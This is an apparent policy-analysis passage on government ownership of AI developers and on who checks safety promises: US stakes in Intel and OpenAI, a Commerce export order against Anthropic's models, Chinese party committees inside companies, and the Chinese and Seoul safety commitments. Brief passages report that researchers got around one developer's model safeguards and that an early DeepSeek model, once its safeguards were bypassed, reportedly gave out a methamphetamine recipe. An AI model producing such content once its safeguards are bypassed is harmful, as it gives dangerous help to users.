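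The US government holds ordinary equity in Intel with deliberately weak rights. In August 2025 it converted an $8.9 billion grant into a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that the government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. These terms give it very little formal power for a shareholder of its size.

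In practice, the government's influence on Intel's business doesn't depend on its votes. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby recount a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had called other technology executives, including Tim Cook of Apple and Elon Musk, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's share price rose by almost 400 percent after the government invested, though chip stocks were rising generally. Even without a board seat, the government can evidently do a great deal for a company in which it owns shares. If it partly owned an AI company, a rival developer might reasonably worry that officials would make similar calls on that company's behalf.

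The proposed 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from a March funding round, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). It was unclear whether other developers also wanted to give up shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported in June that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly.

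Semafor also described a disagreement inside the administration over where to put the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. The choice could decide whether the government gained any control. A fund would be a single shareholder with up to 5 percent of the votes, but shares spread over millions of children's accounts might not be voted together, depending on who voted on the children's behalf. Nobody has published the voting terms, so it is impossible to tell whether the stake would give officials any say over a model's release.

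Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger public stake, with control as an explicit aim. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, of 50 percent of the equity of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would hand over the shares in exact proportion to their outstanding equity, which would presumably stop founders from keeping all the shares with extra votes. A seven-member commission would manage the fund, with one seat for someone with expertise in AI safety.

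With half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions, which need more than half the votes cast, but it could not pass its own without help from other shareholders. Sanders told the Senate that the government would also have equal representation on each company's board, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. If the government's directors voted together, they could block any model release that came before the board, but they would need at least one other director's vote to order an extra month of testing. The commission would also have to weigh public safety against other goals, including worker welfare and financial solvency, so its safety expert might not always persuade a majority of the commissioners.

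| Arrangement | What the government holds or would hold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel | A golden share with vetoes | In force since June 2025 |
| Intel | 9.9%, with no board seat | In force since August 2025; a lawsuit argues that Congress had to authorise it |
| OpenAI and possibly others | 5%, on undisclosed terms | No announced agreement after the preliminary talks of mid-2026 |
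| Sanders's bill | 50%, with equal board representation | No recorded progress since it went to committee in June 2026 |

Both AI proposals are unlikely to succeed. The OpenAI plan would probably need an act of Congress, as Axios noted, because the law that funded the Intel stake does not cover AI developers. The Congressional Research Service wrote in late August that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July, and it seems to have released none since. Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) recorded. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If it became law, companies or their shareholders could challenge its constitutionality.

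The government may already own a small stake in a company that trains AI models. SiliconANGLE reported that in 2026 the government took stakes in nine quantum computing developers, including IBM, which also publishes the Granite language models. The investment was for quantum computers, and there is no sign that it gives officials a say over Granite.

### Intervention without a share

The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows that a government may have little need for golden shares or state directors. On 12 June the department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate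 foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter came after another American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which could expose the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department withdrew the controls on both models four days later.

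The US government held no shares in Anthropic, but with one letter it decided whether two of the company's models could stay on the market, which foreigners could see them and which employees could work with them. Wu Shugang's charter rights at ByteDance seem to give him less power than that. A foreign verifier would have needed an American licence to test either model during those eighteen days, whatever Anthropic had promised.

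The government's legal position was less secure than a shareholder's would have been. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. A golden share with a veto over releases would have avoided the dispute over what counts as an export, because the company would already have agreed to the veto. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published its order or its reasons, and the public learned of the order because Anthropic announced that it was shutting the models down. A state shareholder might have avoided that publicity too, since it could have stopped a launch before anyone outside the company knew it was planned.

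### Abu Dhabi and G42

Other governments are investing as well. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026 to reduce its dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United Arab Emirates has gone much further with G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and has developed Arabic language models. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, owns part of G42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. His government post is more useful for judging G42's safety promises than the exact size of Mubadala's stake.

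Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies backed the deal with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. A verifier could question Smith, whose career does not depend on Abu Dhabi, but he too would need G42's permission to reveal its secrets.

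## What a party committee inside a company can do

Chinese law entitles the Communist Party to set up an organisation inside a company. Its powers depend heavily on who controls the company. In a state-owned company, the party committee can consider major decisions before the board does. In most private companies, the committee has few formal powers over the business, although it may have informal influence.

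### The legal basis

The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full party members, according to the official English text in China Daily (2023). The party has about 100 million members, so nearly every sizeable Chinese company meets this threshold. The form of the organisation depends on how many members it has. Party rules from 2020 for state-owned companies prescribe a branch for 3 to 50 members, a general branch for 50 to 100 and a full committee above that, as Beck and Brødsgaard (2022) explain in *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*.

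Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) repeats the requirement for a party organisation in companies established in China. It also obliges these companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for party activities, which might mean a meeting room, some working time and a small budget. The article gives the party organisation no vote, board seat or right to see company documents.

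A party organisation gets much of its strength from the hierarchy above it. Members elect their secretary for three to five years, but a higher party body must approve the result and can also appoint a secretary itself when it thinks this necessary. Shareholders have no part in the process. The organisation must report to the level above and carry out its decisions. It can ask for a decision to be changed, but if the higher body refuses, it must comply and keep its disagreement private. Members also promise to carry out party decisions and protect party secrets, so a chief engineer who belongs to the party has obligations that do not appear in her employment contract. A government could use the same chain of command to enforce a treaty or to evade one.

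### Who decides in a state-owned company

The Company Law goes much further for companies that the state owns outright or controls through its shares. Since July 2024 it has given their party organisations a "leading role" and required them to study and discuss major business matters. Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy to Law*, writes that China seems to be the only country whose national law lets its main political party take part in corporate governance without being a shareholder.

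The law confirmed an existing practice. The 2020 party rules already required a state-owned company's party committee to discuss major matters before the board could decide them. These matters include company strategy, large investments, restructuring and production safety. Under the same rules, the party secretary should chair the board and the general manager should be deputy secretary. Beck and Brødsgaard found that in October 2019 the oil company CNPC's chairman, general manager and chief accountant were among the eight members of its party group.

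People who work with these committees disagree about how much the committees intervene. Officials at CECEP, a state-owned environmental group, told Beck and Brødsgaard that their committee set the strategic direction and left operations to the board, and that independent directors had an important say on whether big projects made commercial sense. Lawyers interviewed by Zeng described far more intervention, saying that companies set the threshold for a "major" matter so low that many if not all decisions went to the party committee first, and that board meetings had become mostly paperwork. Zeng's account is probably closer to the usual practice, because the CECEP officials had an obvious reason to present their committee as restrained, while Zeng's lawyers came from several cities and worked for or advised different companies.

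A verifier may need to see the party committee's records as well as the board's. Suppose the party committee of a state-owned developer agrees on Monday to release a model, and the board approves the release on Tuesday. If the committee discussed a failed safety test, that discussion might not appear in the board minutes. Some committee members, such as full-time deputy secretaries, may also hold no post in the company. Zeng points out that these members help make the company's most important decisions but do not owe it the duties that directors owe.

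### The smaller role in private companies

The party constitution gives party organisations in private companies a much smaller role. They should carry out party policy, guide and oversee the company's compliance with state law, lead the trade union and promote the company's healthy development. They have no general right to decide major business questions. A voluntary safety commitment is not a law, so a private developer's party organisation would have no clear duty to object if the company broke one, unless the party had adopted it as policy.

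A minority state stake does not bring a company under the stricter rules, so DeepSeek and Moonshot AI count as private for this purpose despite their state investors. An April 2026 draft revision of the law on state-owned assets would put the management of state shareholdings under party leadership. On its face, this would bind the officials who manage a minority stake, but not the company itself.

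### Writing the party into company charters

A company can give its party organisation more power than the law requires by amending its charter (articles of association). In 2015 the party leadership and the government told state-owned companies to do so. They were also bringing more private investors into these companies at the time, and Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, see the policy partly as a way to keep control while the state's shareholdings shrank. In 2017 the agency that manages state-owned companies issued model wording for the amendments.

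The party still needed shareholders' consent, since charter amendments require a two-thirds majority. In January 2017 a proposal at Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to reach that threshold. The agency then suspended amendments at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. Tianjin Real Estate tried again in May, and the proposal passed almost unanimously. Across the market as a whole, Lin's *Institutionalizing Political Influence in Business* found less support among outside shareholders than from the state, with approval rates of 77 percent among minority shareholders and 53 percent among foreign ones.

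To see how companies responded to the policy, Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges for party-related amendments between the start of 2015 and the end of 2018, and read the charter of every company that had made one. They divided the model wording into ten provisions of three kinds. Symbolic provisions acknowledge and fund the party organisation but give it no power over the business. Decision-making provisions require the board or the managers to consult the party committee first. Personnel provisions let the party nominate or supervise managers, or provide for the same people to hold party and company posts.

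The policy was compulsory for state-owned companies, but about 10 percent of them had not complied by the end of 2018. Nearly 6 percent of private companies had amended their charters, although the policy did not apply to them and Lin and Milhaupt could find no public statement suggesting that they should follow it. The companies that did amend their charters chose very different provisions:

| Provision | Type | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
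|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the party constitution | Symbolic | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Set up a party committee | Symbolic | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Fund party activities | Symbolic | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the committee first | Decision-making | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee first | Decision-making | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | Personnel | 65.9% | 22.8% |
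| Set up a party discipline committee | Personnel | 75.8% | 22.1% |
| Top executives also sit on the party committee | Personnel | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Chairman is also party secretary | Personnel | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Full-time deputy party secretary | Personnel | 27.4% | 3.5% |

These percentages exclude companies that adopted no provisions, so they can make intrusive provisions look more common than they were. Boards had to consult the party committee at 36.6 percent of private adopters, which was 53 companies, or about 2 percent of all private companies in the study. Among all state-owned companies in the study, the share was about two-thirds. Only seven private companies provided for the chairman to also be party secretary.

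Private companies were more likely to amend their charters if a director or the chief executive had once held a fairly senior government or party post. The difference was nearly 3 percentage points, which is large relative to the average rate of 6 percent. Private companies with larger direct state shareholdings were also more likely to adopt, and they adopted more provisions, especially on personnel. Large private adopters chose much the same provisions as state-owned companies, while small ones mostly chose symbolic provisions. These are correlations, so they do not show whether state shareholders asked for the provisions or whether companies already close to the state were more likely to have both state shareholders and the provisions.

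### Loyalty and control

Lin and Milhaupt think many private adopters were mainly signalling loyalty to the party. A company that depends on official goodwill gives up almost nothing by promising to respect the party constitution. Most private adopters took only the symbolic provisions. Political connections made a company more likely to amend its charter but had only a weak effect on which provisions it adopted. Loyalty signalling is a weaker explanation for the 53 companies whose boards agreed to consult the committee, because they gave up something of value.

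Even so, Lin and Milhaupt warn against dismissing the amendments as empty rhetoric. If the wording meant nothing, state-owned companies could have pleased the party by copying all ten provisions, but many left out the intrusive ones. Lin found that 14 percent of adopting companies amended their party provisions more than once, and takes this as a sign that managers resisted, mostly over who controlled appointments. Lin adds that an amendment is only a first step and does not guarantee that power has shifted.

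According to a later count by Lin, nearly 37 percent of listed private companies had amended their charters to set up party committees by the end of 2022, but fewer than 5 percent had adopted provisions that gave the committee real power. Most of the growth since 2018 was therefore symbolic. Amendments also became a weaker signal of loyalty after December 2019, when the leadership first called on private companies to set up party committees, because companies that amended their charters later may only have been complying.

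The study grew out of a 2015 argument by Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, another legal scholar, that ownership is a poor guide to how much control the Chinese state has over a company. They argued that the state has less control over its own companies than outsiders assume, because these corporate groups are huge and their managers know far more about the business than the officials who supervise them. They also argued that the state has more influence over private companies than one would expect from who owns their shares, because large companies need good relations with officials to grow and to protect themselves. A private company and a state-owned one may therefore have very similar relationships with the state.

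The charter study supports part of the Milhaupt-Zheng thesis, because some state-owned companies did not follow an instruction from their own controlling shareholder. Lin found that those that resisted tended to be nationally important and to have managers with political influence of their own. But Lin and Milhaupt accept that ownership matters. About 90 percent of state-owned companies amended their charters, compared with 6 percent of private ones, and a state-owned company was about thirty times as likely to require its board to consult the party committee.

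Beck and Brødsgaard give a reason to doubt that the state has weak control over its own companies. The party's central personnel department directly appoints the chairmen and general managers of 51 of the 96 largest state-owned groups, and a manager who wants another post has good reason to cooperate. The thesis seems stronger on private companies, where much of the state's influence is informal and cannot be measured from charters. For example, China's planning body needed no charter provision to restrict American investment in Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance.

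### Four checks for one company

Lin advises anyone judging political influence on a Chinese company to read the detailed provisions in its charter, not just check whether it has a party committee. Three other facts help show whether the committee can use the powers the charter gives it, or has power that the charter does not mention.

| What to check | Suggests little power | Suggests real power |
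|---|---|---|
| Charter text | It only acknowledges and funds the party organisation | The board or managers must consult the committee, or the party nominates managers |
| The secretary's other job | Junior manager or administrator | Chairman or chief executive |
| Overlap with management | Few senior managers sit on the committee | The people who approve model releases sit on it |
| Who appoints the secretary | Members elect a colleague and the higher party body approves the result | The higher party body sends its own candidate |

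The secretary's job can be hard to interpret. If a founder is also the party secretary, the party may have gained influence over the founder, or the founder may have taken the post to keep outsiders from running the committee. Knowing how the founder got the post would help to distinguish the two. A full-time secretary could be organising study sessions or watching the managers every day, and her previous employer may be the best clue to which.

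A party committee is not always a sign of control. On Lin's figures, more than 85 percent of the party provisions in private companies' charters in 2022 gave the committee no real power. Many of these committees may do little beyond holding meetings and collecting dues.

A charter that does not mention the party does not prove that a company is independent of it. State-owned companies had party committees that helped to choose managers long before the 2015 policy wrote them into charters. Lin and Milhaupt also looked at 113 state-owned companies that had still not amended their charters by the end of 2018. Public information showed that the chairman was also party secretary at 14 of them, and that the board or managers consulted the committee before making decisions at three. The true numbers may be higher, because a company can consult its committee without announcing it. Party representatives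 can also press for influence directly. *Against Atrophy* (2019), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, describes representatives inside foreign companies in China who demanded a say in promotions and layoffs.

An investigator can therefore give an intrusive provision considerable weight but should conclude very little from a charter that is silent.

### Applying the checks to AI developers

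The research on party committees covers listed companies in general and large state-owned groups. It does not show what any particular AI developer's charter contains or who runs its party organisation. The closest figure in Lin and Milhaupt's study is for information technology, where 16 percent of listed companies had amended their charters by the end of 2018, one of the lowest rates of any industry. That figure is too broad and too old to support a judgement about a particular developer today, so anyone assessing a developer has to check that company's own charter and party leadership.

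iFlytek, which makes speech software and the Spark language models, trades in Shenzhen. Its charter should be on CNINFO, the official disclosure site that Lin and Milhaupt searched. A reader can look for the terms 党组织 (party organisation) and 党委 (party committee), and then for any duty to consult the committee or any party right to nominate managers. A bare mention would reveal little, because a 2018 governance code already tells every company listed on the mainland to set up a party organisation.

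Zhipu is a mainland company with shares in Hong Kong, where listed companies also have to publish their charters. The evidence on how many intrusive provisions to expect in its charter is mixed. State-owned companies listed outside the mainland adopted about one fewer of the ten provisions than other state-owned adopters, possibly because foreign investors disliked them. But private companies with direct state shareholders tended to adopt more, and Zhipu has state investors. Reading the charter would be much more reliable than inferring its contents from either pattern.

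The parent companies of SenseTime and Alibaba are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The article on party organisations in China's Company Law covers only companies established in China, so a Cayman charter would not normally mention the party, whether or not the Chinese subsidiaries that employ the researchers have party committees. To find out, an investigator would need the charters of those subsidiaries, which do not usually publish them.

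Even with the right charter, the other three checks may be difficult. Beck and Brødsgaard note that Chinese rules do not require state-owned companies to disclose who sits on their party committees or when the committees meet. Outsiders should not expect private companies to disclose more. Company news pages and executives' biographies sometimes name the party secretary. A foreign government negotiating an agreement could ask each developer for a list of committee members and their company posts, and an explanation of how the secretary got the job.

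DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not listed on a stock exchange, and the National People's Congress does not require registrars to publish company charters. DeepSeek's charter would become public if the company listed in Shanghai, because the Company Law requires a company to attach its charter to its prospectus.

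## What the safety commitments say and who checks them

Most Chinese AI developers keep their charters private, but their safety commitments are public. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), seventeen companies promised to put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of AI safety, and to have experts attack their models to find weaknesses before each release or update (red-teaming). They also promised to protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks, and to test the security of their hardware and software regularly. Finally, they promised to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks, and to study newer dangers, such as those from AI agents and robots.

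The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax. Two others, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, belong to state-owned groups that later invested in DeepSeek. Moonshot AI and StepFun were not on the original list.

The legal names on that list matter because no clause extends a signatory's promises to its parent or sister companies. ByteDance signed through a cloud-computing subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine. DeepSeek signed through a company in Beijing, but the state's known shares are in the Hangzhou company. A foreign government that wants to rely on the promises should therefore get a signature from the company that trains the models.

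### The Chinese and Seoul texts compared

Sixteen companies from several countries had signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) seven months earlier. The two texts cover much of the same ground:

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name a safety leader and set up a specialised team | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
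| Risk limits | Set "realistic" baselines for risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and monitor how close each model is |
| Testing | Red-team models before release or update | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training |
| A model that is too dangerous | Have a process for reducing risks | Do not develop or release it if the risks would stay above the thresholds |
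| Data | Detect tampering, encrypt data and control access | No general clause |
| Infrastructure | Run regular break-in tests and plan for incidents | Invest in cybersecurity, particularly for unreleased models |
| Open-source models | Take "appropriate" safety measures | No specific clause |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Do much the same, and publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
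| Research | Study risks from agents and robots, and share the findings | Prioritise research on risks to society |
| Outsiders | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" | Explain what part governments and others play in assessing risks |

The Seoul commitments are much stronger than the Chinese text on what to do about a model that is too dangerous. A signatory has to set a risk limit in advance and stop if it cannot bring the risk below that limit. Under the Chinese text, a developer could find a severe danger, follow its own process for reducing it, release the model with much of the danger remaining, and plausibly claim to have kept its word. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy. The Chinese text is more detailed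 on data security. It also covers open-source releases, which is useful because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models.

The Seoul commitments have weaknesses too. Each company sets its own thresholds and can withhold some commercially sensitive information from the public. The company's home government may help set the thresholds and may receive details that the public does not. Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's G42 both signed, and their home governments have a financial interest in them through state investors.

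CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutes, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. In July it revised the Chinese text and published it as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The revision added promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, and removed a reference to studying "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. It still contains no threshold at which a company must stop.

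### Signatures, frameworks and grades

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories. On 7 February 2025 the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added more Chinese companies to the list, including MiniMax. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counted three Chinese signatories. The third was the start-up 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

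The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. A framework sets out a company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments. A month later the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed Zhipu's framework as published. But its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists the framework as unpublished. The institute may have corrected a mistake or changed its view of what counts as a framework. Because the listings conflict, confirming that Zhipu has a framework requires seeing the document.

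At least one Seoul signatory outside China, the French developer Mistral, also missed the deadline and had still not published a framework by June 2026. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), twelve companies worldwide published frameworks in 2025, and implementation was mixed.

The Chinese commitments set no deadline, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has been following up on them. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the data they use for safety tests, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly published their own accounts of their progress that July.

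AI Frontiers found it notable that DeepSeek was missing from the revised commitments of July 2025. Its absence is weak evidence that it had lost interest, because CAICT's announcement named the research institutions that presented the new text but did not list any companies as signatories.

No independent body seems to have assessed the seventeen companies against the Chinese commitments clause by clause. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's index, for which seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Zhipu, which the index calls Z.ai, and Alibaba each got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F. xAI and Mistral also got Fs, while Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

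Some of the index's findings bear on specific Chinese promises. It describes two safety teams at Alibaba, one for its Qwen models and one for the whole group, which fits the promise to set up a specialised team. Zhipu got some credit for preparing for incidents. But all three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment because they had published so little about their testing. They may have tested poorly, or they may have tested well and kept the results private.

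The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, so their grades depend entirely on public material. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. The grades are therefore more useful for seeing what a company has published than for judging how safe it is.

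### How voluntary the Chinese commitments are

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which launched the Chinese commitments, is not fully independent of the state. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) reports that a group of institutions led by four state bodies founded the alliance in October 2017. The four were the industry ministry, the science ministry, the country's main economic planning body and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator linked to the golden shares at ByteDance and Alibaba.

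CAICT manages the alliance, and CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general. Companies made up 511 of the 567 members that Luong and Arnold could identify in 2020. But state-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair positions, compared with 9 percent of ordinary memberships.

The alliance also offers funding. The start-up iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies and 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund. Some Chinese industry alliances also help the party establish itself inside private companies. Luong and Arnold describe one in Guangzhou that arranged agreements for this purpose between its private and state-owned members. They do not report that the AI alliance has done the same.

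A company might therefore sign to please a ministry or to improve its chances of a subsidy. It might also sign because it expects the promises to become law. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects this to happen again gives up little by signing early and may gain some influence over the rules.

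Still, there is no public evidence that anyone ordered a company to sign. Moonshot AI and StepFun were missing from the original list of signatories, and state investors bought into both in 2026. If the two companies refused an invitation, refusing does not seem to have hurt them much. The commitments also have no binding enforcement, as Concordia AI points out, so a company that signed under pressure could then do very little to meet them.

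It is hard to find an independent judge of whether companies keep their promises, because CAICT manages the body that launched the commitments, collects the companies' reports and runs its own safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a first batch of assessments in 2026. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese institutions that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, says companies have a commercial reason to take part because they can show customers a good score. CAICT also belongs to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry, which affects how much a foreigner can infer from a favourable report.

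### What Chinese law already requires

Some of the promises repeat legal duties. Since 2023, developers have had to register chatbots and image generators with the government before offering them to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) compares the process to licensing. The company tests its model against a bank of questions and gives regulators access to the model. The provincial and national internet authorities must then both approve it. Companies had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024.

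A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what the tests must cover. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, the question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and developers must update it at least once a month. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

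For a public chatbot, the promise to test before release partly restates the law. China's cybersecurity and data protection laws also cover many of the promises about data and infrastructure. The commitments add more where the law has narrow requirements or none. A company promises to test for dangers the standard omits, name a safety leader, tell the public about its safety measures and publish its research. The promise to red-team could also cover models that a company offers only to other businesses.

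The registration of DeepSeek's chatbot shows that the company satisfied a regulator that could have kept the product off the market, but it gives little evidence of whether DeepSeek would keep a promise that no regulator enforces.

### What "safety" means

The word *anquan* in the commitments' Chinese title can mean safety or security, and Chinese officials use it for dangers ranging from hacking to political unrest. Foreign analysts disagree about which dangers the signatories had in mind.

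Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees Chinese companies' commitments converging with those of foreign companies. The Chinese and Seoul texts share promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical words. He thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones and that Chinese officials often create a domestic version of a foreign idea before accepting it internationally.

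The China Media Project argues that the signatories understand safety mainly as the political security of the party. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standard that puts socialist values first. A body involved in drafting that standard also helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, Alibaba's recommended some, but Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and praised the government's work instead.

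Both arguments rely on indirect evidence. Similar wording shows that the drafters probably knew the Seoul text, but not that Chinese companies run the same tests as foreign ones. The China Media Project has good evidence of what the CAC wants from chatbots, but the industry ministry's think tank led the commitments, which mention neither socialist values nor biological weapons. They single out industry, education, healthcare, finance and law for testing.

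CAICT's own tests cover both kinds of safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that they included gender bias, violence and "public order and morality", but also signs of "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. The review also found that an early draft of the testing rules for chatbots mentioned deception by AI and biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

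China's leaders have since paid more attention to the dangers that worry foreign safety researchers. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping made his first known mention of humans losing control of AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Forum*. Arcesati doubted that this yet reflected the foreign concern about models pursuing their own goals. She noted that "controllable", a common term in Chinese AI policy, can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer, expected stricter testing before release.

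The written commitments do converge, but the political reading fits the mandatory tests better. A company could run the tests the law requires, never check whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, and still say it had tested for safety. A foreign government should therefore specify in any agreement which tests it wants.

### What an outsider could check

The promises differ greatly in how easily an outsider could detect a breach:

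| Kind of promise | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Published document | Publishing a safety framework (Seoul) | Whether it exists, what it contains and whether it changes |
| Test result | Red-teaming a model before release (both) | Whether the released model fails a similar test |
| Internal process | Putting a specialised team in charge of safety (Chinese) | Little without access to staff and records |
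| Decision not to train or release | Stopping if the risk stays above a threshold (Seoul) | Whether the company released the model, but usually not what it knew or what it trained in secret |

Documents are the easiest to check, although the changing entry for Zhipu shows that even they can cause confusion. A document can also be accurate but nearly useless. For example, a company would keep its promise to publish a framework even if that framework were vague and had no measurable thresholds.

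Test results are more informative when outsiders can repeat the tests. Singer mentions an early DeepSeek model that had easily bypassed safeguards and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. A result like that shows what a released model will do, but not whether the company tested it properly before release.

Public traces of a company's internal processes are easy to misread. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Job advertisements and staff profiles might confirm that the department exists, but they would not show whether its head can delay a launch or whether a state director or party secretary can overrule her.

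A promise not to train or release a dangerous model is probably the most valuable kind, and it is the hardest to check. If a developer breaks a promise to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, outsiders may discover the danger by testing the released model, though perhaps too late. They may never learn that such a model exists if the developer trains it and uses it only inside the company. Only the Seoul commitments include such a promise, so DeepSeek and Alibaba have not made it under either text.

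### American companies that changed their promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. Under its new framework, it would only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The US government held no shares in Anthropic, and competition is enough to explain such changes. If a Chinese developer weakened a promise, that alone would not show that a state shareholder had asked it to.

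It is debatable whether the American companies broke the Seoul commitments. The text lets signatories change their approach if they publish the change and the reasons for it. But the promise not to develop or release a model whose risks are too high has no exception for a company whose rivals do so.

Outsiders noticed the changes because they could compare the old frameworks with the new ones. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no framework by June 2026, so they had no public thresholds to weaken. Counting abandoned promises would make these three companies look more reliable than Anthropic, even though Anthropic had promised far more in writing.

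## How a state presence changes the value of a promise

Competition can make a safety promise harder to keep, as it probably did with Anthropic's promise to pause. Whether a company then keeps its word depends partly on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. Becker (1974) applied this idea to lawbreaking in *Crime and Punishment*, where he assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

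The same reasoning gives a simple condition for a company that has made a costly promise. It keeps the promise if:

gain from breach < chance of detection × penalty after detection

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a month of safety tests. To deter it, the penalty must exceed $250 million if the chance of being caught is 40 percent, and $1 billion if the chance is 10 percent. Becker wrote that people with experience of the courts commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters more than a heavier punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. If companies respond in the same way, heavier penalties may not make up for poor detection.

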